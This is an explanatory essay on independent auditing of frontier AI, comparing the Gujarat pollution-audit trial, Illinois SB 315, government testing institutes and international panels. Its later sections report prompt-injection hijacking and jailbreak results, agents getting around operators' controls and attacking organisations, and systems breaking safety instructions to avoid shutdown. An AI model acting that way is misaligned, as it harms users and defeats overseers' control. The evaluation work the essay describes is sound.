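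In 2002 Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited, but it still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Congress also did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported such a rule, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

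Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the companies they rate pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factories hired and paid the auditors. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), much less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors had probably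 not taken the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half of them in a new system for two years:

- Random assignment: each factory had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random.
- Central payment: auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
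- Re-checks: independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so honest reports put these factories at the greatest risk.

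Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

The parts of the new system support one another. Without re-checks, a factory could secretly pay its auditor for a good report. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would get more work. If the fee were too low, an honest auditor would lose money. But the researchers tested all the parts together, so they could not tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

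The evidence is strong for Gujarat but weaker for AI. A second pollution reading shows fairly well whether the first was honest, while two honest AI auditors could disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. Re-checks would work best on factual findings, such as whether a developer ran a test, what the result was and which model it released. The trial also does not show whether an industry would accept a permanent levy, because the auditors' fees came from money raised for the study.

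### What Illinois requires

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

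The auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the result. These rules prohibit a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still hope that leniency will bring another contract next year.

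The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the developer must keep the full report, but that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it.

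Illinois's system is therefore closer to Gujarat's old rules than to the reformed ones. It is weaker in one respect, because Gujarat's regulator received the full reports. Illinois officials don't receive them, so they would find it hard to organise re-checks.

Another weakness is that the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The law requires the company to write one, but the company decides most of what it commits to. If a developer weakens a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied with the weaker version. Such an audit would still be useful in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics read the same framework differently. But a yearly audit might settle such a dispute only months after the model's release.

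Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the law as requiring audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough, so auditors will have to help develop the standards by which others judge their work.

The penalties are also small. The fine can be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while a level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more. A company that compared only these amounts might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to have a thorough audit. Bad publicity and the loss of cautious customers would probably matter more than the fine.

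### How other laws compare

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took effect earlier but requires less. Developers that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

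| | Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of check | Pollution audit | Audit of the developer | Evaluation of the model |
| Who chooses the assessor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The code does not say |
| What the assessor sees | The factory and its emissions | All materials reasonably necessary | The model and information needed to test it |
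| Who receives the results | The regulator | The developer; the public gets a summary and a redacted copy | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases |
| Start | 2009 | 2028 | 2025 |

New York's RAISE Act originally contained an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had great influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology lobbyists also fought the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. The law passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

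The two companies' position fits Askell and colleagues' theory, since a developer that already pays for outside checks loses less to its rivals if they must pay too. But the reporter Amy Miller (2026) wrote in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that industry lobbyists planned to seek changes before the law takes effect.

In July 2026 California did not require independent audits either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 813, a bill introduced there in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would have a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, where people could report misconduct.

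SB 813's original approach could attract developers that no law requires to be audited, but it would reward them for finding the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. A register like AB 1405's could help exclude bad auditors but would not by itself require any company to hire a good one.

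A federal law could prevent developers from facing different rules in each state. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The firm lists the draft among proposals under which independent audits are being considered.

### Pooled funding

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would use it to hire the auditors. Germany's TÜV inspection associations began in a similar way. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, boiler owners formed an association and paid for its inspectors through membership dues, so an inspector could fail one owner's boiler without losing his income.

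The TÜV name alone does not guarantee a reliable inspection. Companies descended from the TÜV associations now also sell inspections directly to clients. In 2018 one of them, TÜV Süd, certified the stability of a dam in Brumadinho, Brazil, for the mining company Vale. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV Süd denies legal responsibility.

A fund for AI audits would be cheap compared with what the industry spends. If ten developers each needed an audit costing $5 million a year, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work, the total would be $60 million a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan to spend about 12,000 times as much on capital investments in 2026.

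Deciding who controls the fund would be harder than deciding its size. If the developers ran it, they could favour lenient auditors jointly instead of separately. A government might treat companies more impartially but could want its own country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body with several sources of money and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove these members.

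Insurers could also pay the auditor. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate reports. But a policy limits the insurer's losses, much as bankruptcy limits a company's, so insurance would improve the analysis of ordinary accidents more than the analysis of catastrophic risk.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way of paying auditors because there is little evidence about which works best. They want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before the profession gets used to being paid by developers.

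### Lenient auditors and box-ticking

A developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a certain violation. A developer assigned one of them at random has a 40% chance of escaping notice. If it could learn in advance what each auditor would find, it would have a 92% chance of being able to choose one that would miss the violation. Real developers cannot learn this much, but an auditor's past reports and reputation would give them some idea.

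Assigning auditors at random from an approved list would largely solve this problem. Developers could object that this forces them to show their secrets to strangers, or to auditors who also work for their rivals. A law could let them reject an auditor because of a specific conflict of interest, but not because of its findings in other audits.

Even a strict auditor can check the wrong things. When a measure becomes a target, companies improve the measure rather than what it was meant to track, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An auditor could confirm that a company held every required safety meeting without learning whether anyone there had the power to stop a release. Formal standards also tend to take years to change, while AI systems change within months.

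Brundage and colleagues therefore want the general goals of audits to stay fixed while the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests and could follow up on unexpected problems. They would write down their questions and criteria before seeing the results, which would make it harder to select favourable results afterwards. An oversight body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit and could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that did poor work.

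Flexibility gives a lenient auditor more room to excuse a client. Giving auditors this freedom is safer if the client cannot choose or dismiss them.

### Too few auditors and too many secrets

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has about 15 to 20 employees.

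This may be enough for basic audits. If each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index needed ten auditors for six months a year, the audits would take 45 person-years of work annually. The shortage would be much worse at the higher levels, which require several teams and permanent monitoring. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers and having accounting firms or security companies work with AI specialists. If a law requires more audits than the profession can do well, auditors will probably work less thoroughly.

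The small number of developers also makes independence harder. An auditor with nine equal clients and no other business would get 11% of its revenue from each, above the 10% limit common elsewhere. Many experts also own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading audits of those companies but let them help with technical work if they disclosed their holdings.

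Developers worry that auditors will leak secrets. Companies considering a merger already manage this risk by showing sensitive files to a separate team that takes no part in commercial decisions. AI auditors could work in the developer's offices on monitored computers, and different auditors could see different parts of the evidence. An auditor who revealed secrets could face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise.

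The auditor also has secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that lets an outsider test a model while each side keeps its material private, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

These methods can reduce the danger of leaks but not remove it, especially if one firm audits several rivals. That danger is a good reason to limit who sees a full report, but not to let the developer choose the auditor, since an auditor from a central list could follow the same security rules.

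### Safe harbours for independent researchers

Researchers outside the official system can find faults that an auditor misses, and a developer cannot end their work by hiring someone else. But those who try to get past a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service. They risk losing their accounts or being sued, even if they only want to report a weakness. A safe harbour is a rule that protects such research when it meets certain conditions.

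In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for researchers. Brundage and colleagues proposed protecting researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they act in good faith, report faults responsibly and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions. Many companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, so AI developers could adopt such rules without waiting for a law.

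Safe harbours are particularly useful for testing how a developer responds to misuse. An official evaluator with a special account cannot easily learn whether the company would notice an ordinary customer who split a harmful project across several accounts. A researcher with ordinary accounts could find out, but only by breaking the rules.

People with bad intentions could also abuse the protection by claiming to be researchers after the company caught them. Requiring researchers to follow published rules for testing would make this excuse harder to use. Some dangerous work, such as testing whether a model can design a new pathogen, would still need closer supervision.

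Official auditors may also need legal protection, because a developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue an auditor that has much less money. Fear of such a lawsuit could keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems. But if the law protected even careless auditors, victims of an accident might be unable to recover money from either the auditor or the developer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow accepted good practice, but the profession has not yet written the standards that would define it.

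## Government institutes that test their own and their rivals' models

A government can test AI models with its own staff, so no developer chooses or pays the assessor. Two of the best-known institutes doing this are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small centre in the US Department of Commerce, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026.

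Unlike a company or a private auditor, a government institute can use secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. CAISI's tasks include developing tests with the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence and energy, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). An institute can also obtain versions of models that competitors would be unlikely to give each other. For a comparison in July 2026, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that lacked the public versions' outer layer of safeguards.

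An institute sells no models, but it belongs to a government that wants its own country's companies to win. An alarming finding about a domestic model could slow down one of those companies, while one about a foreign model could help keep a competitor out of the market. The institute therefore has a reason to be strict with foreign models and lenient with domestic ones.

### New names in London and Washington

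Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee by letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a government press release quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

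The change narrowed the institute's work on social harms more than its work on catastrophic risk. Kyle told MPs in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticises a different part of the change, a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. AI Now, a research group often critical of large technology companies, warned that using frontier models in defence itself creates security risks.

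In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of "adversaries", study how widely people use foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden features that give an outsider control).

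Lutnick also told CAISI to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. CAISI therefore both assesses American companies' products and promotes those companies' interests abroad.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, described the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, expected the institute's core mission to continue. Both were partly right, because CAISI kept testing for dangerous abilities but also began measuring who was ahead in AI.

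The word "demonstrable" has not entirely excluded loss of control, though it could have, because loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls. Several such incidents had happened by then.

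### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September CAISI reported on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. Some were public, while CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary by CAISI's parent agency, gives these main results:

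- Performance: the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. On software and hacking tasks, it solved over 20% more.
- Cost: one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.
- Hijacking: an attacker can hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to obey such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
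- Jailbreaking: with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Political content: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- Adoption: downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST was more cautious in its summary, writing that the security faults and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

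The results for hijacking and jailbreaking depend partly on how CAISI ran the models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). A developer that hosts a model can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but a downloaded copy comes without them. CAISI acknowledged in a later report that tests of Chinese developers' own online services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

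CAISI's method was right for some purposes, since an attacker would prefer a copy without filters, and an American business might run one to avoid sending its data to China. But the 94% figure doesn't estimate how often DeepSeek's own app would answer such requests. The fairest comparison is with gpt-oss, because it is also open-weight and can run without OpenAI's filters.

### Whether rivalry distorted the results

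The American government presented the DeepSeek report as part of a contest. Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", a phrase that the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted. The choice of what to measure also suited the American side. The report covered cost and adoption, which matter to companies competing for customers but are of little use for judging danger. CAISI also measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's claims, but its headline results included no similar test for the American government's claims.

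The report also listed weaker performance among DeepSeek's shortcomings, although a weaker model is usually less dangerous. ExploitBench, for example, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. In figures that came out after the report, a Chinese model that refused none of the tasks scored 21% on this test, while Mythos Preview scored 57% with its outer safeguards off. A thief who stole the American model could do more harm with it than with the less restricted Chinese one.

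CAISI's measurements may still be accurate. The DeepSeek models are open-weight, so anyone, including researchers in China, can repeat the public tests and could easily expose false numbers. CAISI has also published results that do not favour the United States. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its main finding on cost the year before.

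The measurements are therefore more reliable than the policy conclusion. They support a warning against giving an unprotected DeepSeek agent access to passwords, but they do not show that all foreign AI is dangerous, because CAISI tested models from only one foreign company. A business would also need to know how much of the weakness its own filters could correct.

### Later tests of Chinese models

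CAISI's later reports are more careful about comparisons over time. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, using a method from school testing called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted each model's ability into a score, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

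The size of the lag depends on the choice of tests. On the science and mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within six percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a hacking test, a test of abstract reasoning and a private software test, it was 33 to 39 points behind. DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look worse. It also used private questions, which a developer cannot easily train a model to answer.

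In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described a model from the Beijing company Z.ai as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model matched an American one about six months older in general ability and one about four months older in hacking ability. CAISI made some effort to be fair to Z.ai. It reproduced two of the company's results to check its own set-up, and it used the company's recommended wording for mathematics questions, which raised the scores by 5–10%.

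The findings on safety were mixed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing an attack but did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so it is weak evidence about how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

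AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and reached a similar conclusion about its hacking ability. On short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, the same American model CAISI had named, while on long simulated attacks it matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two institutes belong to allied governments, so their agreement does not rule out a shared bias against China, although a narrowing gap does not help anyone who wants to show that America dominates.

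CAISI continued to test models for political content. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI questioned it in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An institute that tests only in its own language could miss this difference.

### What the public learns about American models

American models rarely get reports of the same kind. In late 2024, the US and British institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models' release. Since the US institute became CAISI, every assessment of a named model in NIST's list of its publications has been of a Chinese model. These reports include American models mainly for comparison. A reader can learn from them that Mythos Preview is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but not whether CAISI thinks Mythos Preview's safeguards are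 good enough.

The difference has a practical reason besides national loyalty. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission and publish what it likes, but its access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements, and a developer that disliked a public report could withdraw. AISI also relies on voluntary access and has still published detailed results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so depending on developers does not always prevent an institute from publishing.

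The White House has also been secretive about testing. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but more than a month later it had not made the framework public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A government has good reason to keep test questions secret, but less reason to hide who tests the models, when they do it and what happens after a bad result.

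By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is otherwise almost the same as the one Lutnick set out in 2025.

A larger change may be in who supervises the staff. Two former officials said the government had asked them to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders know little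 about how the arrangement works.

The centre also lacks money and stable leadership. Its yearly budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. That would pay for only a few of the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

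The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre did not stop completely. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in mid-August, and the centre published its advice on incidents in October. But for most of a year in which American AI agents attacked several outside organisations, the models it publicly assessed were Chinese.

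### How Chinese bodies test models

China requires developers to do more testing than the United States does, but much of it concerns what models say about politics. A 2024 technical standard from the country's cybersecurity standards committee requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks includes content that violates "core socialist values". A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

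A Chinese company could therefore fail CAISI's test of political content because it complied with Chinese rules. The two governments want opposite results on political content, so common testing of it would be difficult. They have no such conflict over testing whether a model helps people make pathogens.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done work closer to AISI's. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. It set a "yellow line" for early warning in each area and a "red line" at which developers should stop. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry.

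The laboratory judged both countries' models by the same thresholds, which CAISI has not done in its public reports. However, the laboratory also develops its own models, so it has a commercial and scientific stake that CAISI and AISI lack. Its hacking results are out of date because models have improved greatly since the tests.

China has no single counterpart to AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and mainly represents them abroad. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would therefore have to find out which Chinese organisation had done the testing and whether it could speak for the government.

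### Scale AI and Meta

Institutes with small budgets rely on private companies for some of their work. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers, as a partner in building evaluations. Four months later, Meta, whose models those evaluations could be used to test, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

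The partnership continued, and in October 2026 it produced its first benchmark, DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

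Scale keeps the questions private, but this protects the test only if Meta, which owns part of Scale, can't see them either. Scale could also favour Meta without leaking anything, for example by choosing types of question that Meta's models handle well. No evidence has emerged that Scale did either, and the government chose chemistry as the subject.

This conflict of interest did not yet exist in February 2025, so a check then would have missed it. An institute could require partners to report changes of ownership, and could review its agreement with any partner that reports one. It could also have its own staff write some of the questions and compare how each developer's models score on those and on the partner's questions.

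### Joint testing between countries

In November 2024, ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, so the network could not compare the methods of the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced models.

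In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the general knowledge of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent facts not in a given text, and its ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. For example, two institutes might ask the same questions but allow answers of different lengths, or run versions of the model compressed in different ways.

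A later exercise led by Singapore tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and jailbreaking. AI models graded the answers, and the participants checked the grades against human judgements and found that their reliability varied between languages. The tested models' safeguards also varied, so a country that relied on English tests could overestimate how safe a model was for its own citizens. A third exercise tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking, mainly to improve the testing methods.

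These exercises show how coordination can improve analysis even when the institutes are honest and competent. If two institutes get different results, they can compare their procedures and find out why. But most of this work used models that anyone could download, and no decision about whether to release a dangerous model depended on the results.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, within a week of its release and before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so an open-weight model could now, at least occasionally, take over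 a small, poorly defended network by itself.

The institutes called the results preliminary because they had run only a few tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. The same document gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report earlier that month gave 21%. The difference does not change the ranking, but a rule requiring stronger safeguards above 22% would have applied to the model under the first score and not the second.

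In December 2025 the wider network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the institutes in London and Washington had, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what the joint exercises had mostly been about. The network has since published a list of good practices and open questions in measurement. Governments that disagree about regulation may find it easier to cooperate on measurement, because agreeing how to count a model's successful attacks does not oblige any of them to restrict the model.

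## International scientific panels on AI risk

The institutes that test models together belong to friendly governments, and China is not part of their network. Scientists from rival countries can more easily work together on a summary of published research, because nobody has to hand over a model or reveal a test. Two international groups now write such summaries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which deals with the risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI. He and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations (UN) body that covers the benefits and harms of AI.

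### How the two bodies work

The British government commissioned the Safety Report at a summit in November 2023, with the support of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes its early rules. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, held with the Oxford Martin School. The UN General Assembly set the rules for the newer UN panel in an August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

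| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of advanced general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | A chair and a team of writers, with advisers whom governments nominate | 40 experts whom the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Funding | Mainly the British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
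| Interested parties | People from industry may advise, but the chair decides | Members must disclose conflicts of interest |
| Control of the text | The chair | The panel, by broad consensus |
| Frequency | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on particular themes |

Thirty governments, the EU and the UN each had a representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel who could comment on drafts and record dissent. Over 70 experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024, according to Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The British AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, hosted the secretariat (UK government, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, 2024), so a government with its own AI ambitions paid the staff. The chair's full control of the text limits that government's influence but also makes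 the report depend heavily on one person's judgement.

The UN panel spreads this power among 40 people. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. UN staff help with the drafting but answer to the panel on content.

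The rules on conflicts of interest became stricter during the negotiations. An early United Nations draft (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, while a later one (2025) required it. Members must also keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require them to recuse themselves from subjects in which they have an interest.

Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but they can end its work through the General Assembly, which may reconsider the panel's mandate at its session beginning in September 2027. Panel members who want the work to continue therefore have some reason to avoid offending too many governments.

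### What they have concluded about catastrophic risk

In the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio and his co-authors found broad agreement that existing AI systems could not yet escape human control. Experts disagreed about the years ahead. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition, published in February, again found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control, but it also found that they were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

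The UN panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". According to the panel, no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The panel also reported that some systems broke their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

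The panel was less certain about weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but the panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of this danger.

Neither body estimates the probability of a catastrophe. A government can learn from them that existing methods cannot rule one out, but not whether the chance is closer to 0.1% or 10%. Experts disagree so widely that giving no estimate is probably honest, but it does little to help a government decide how much delay or spending a reduction in risk is worth.

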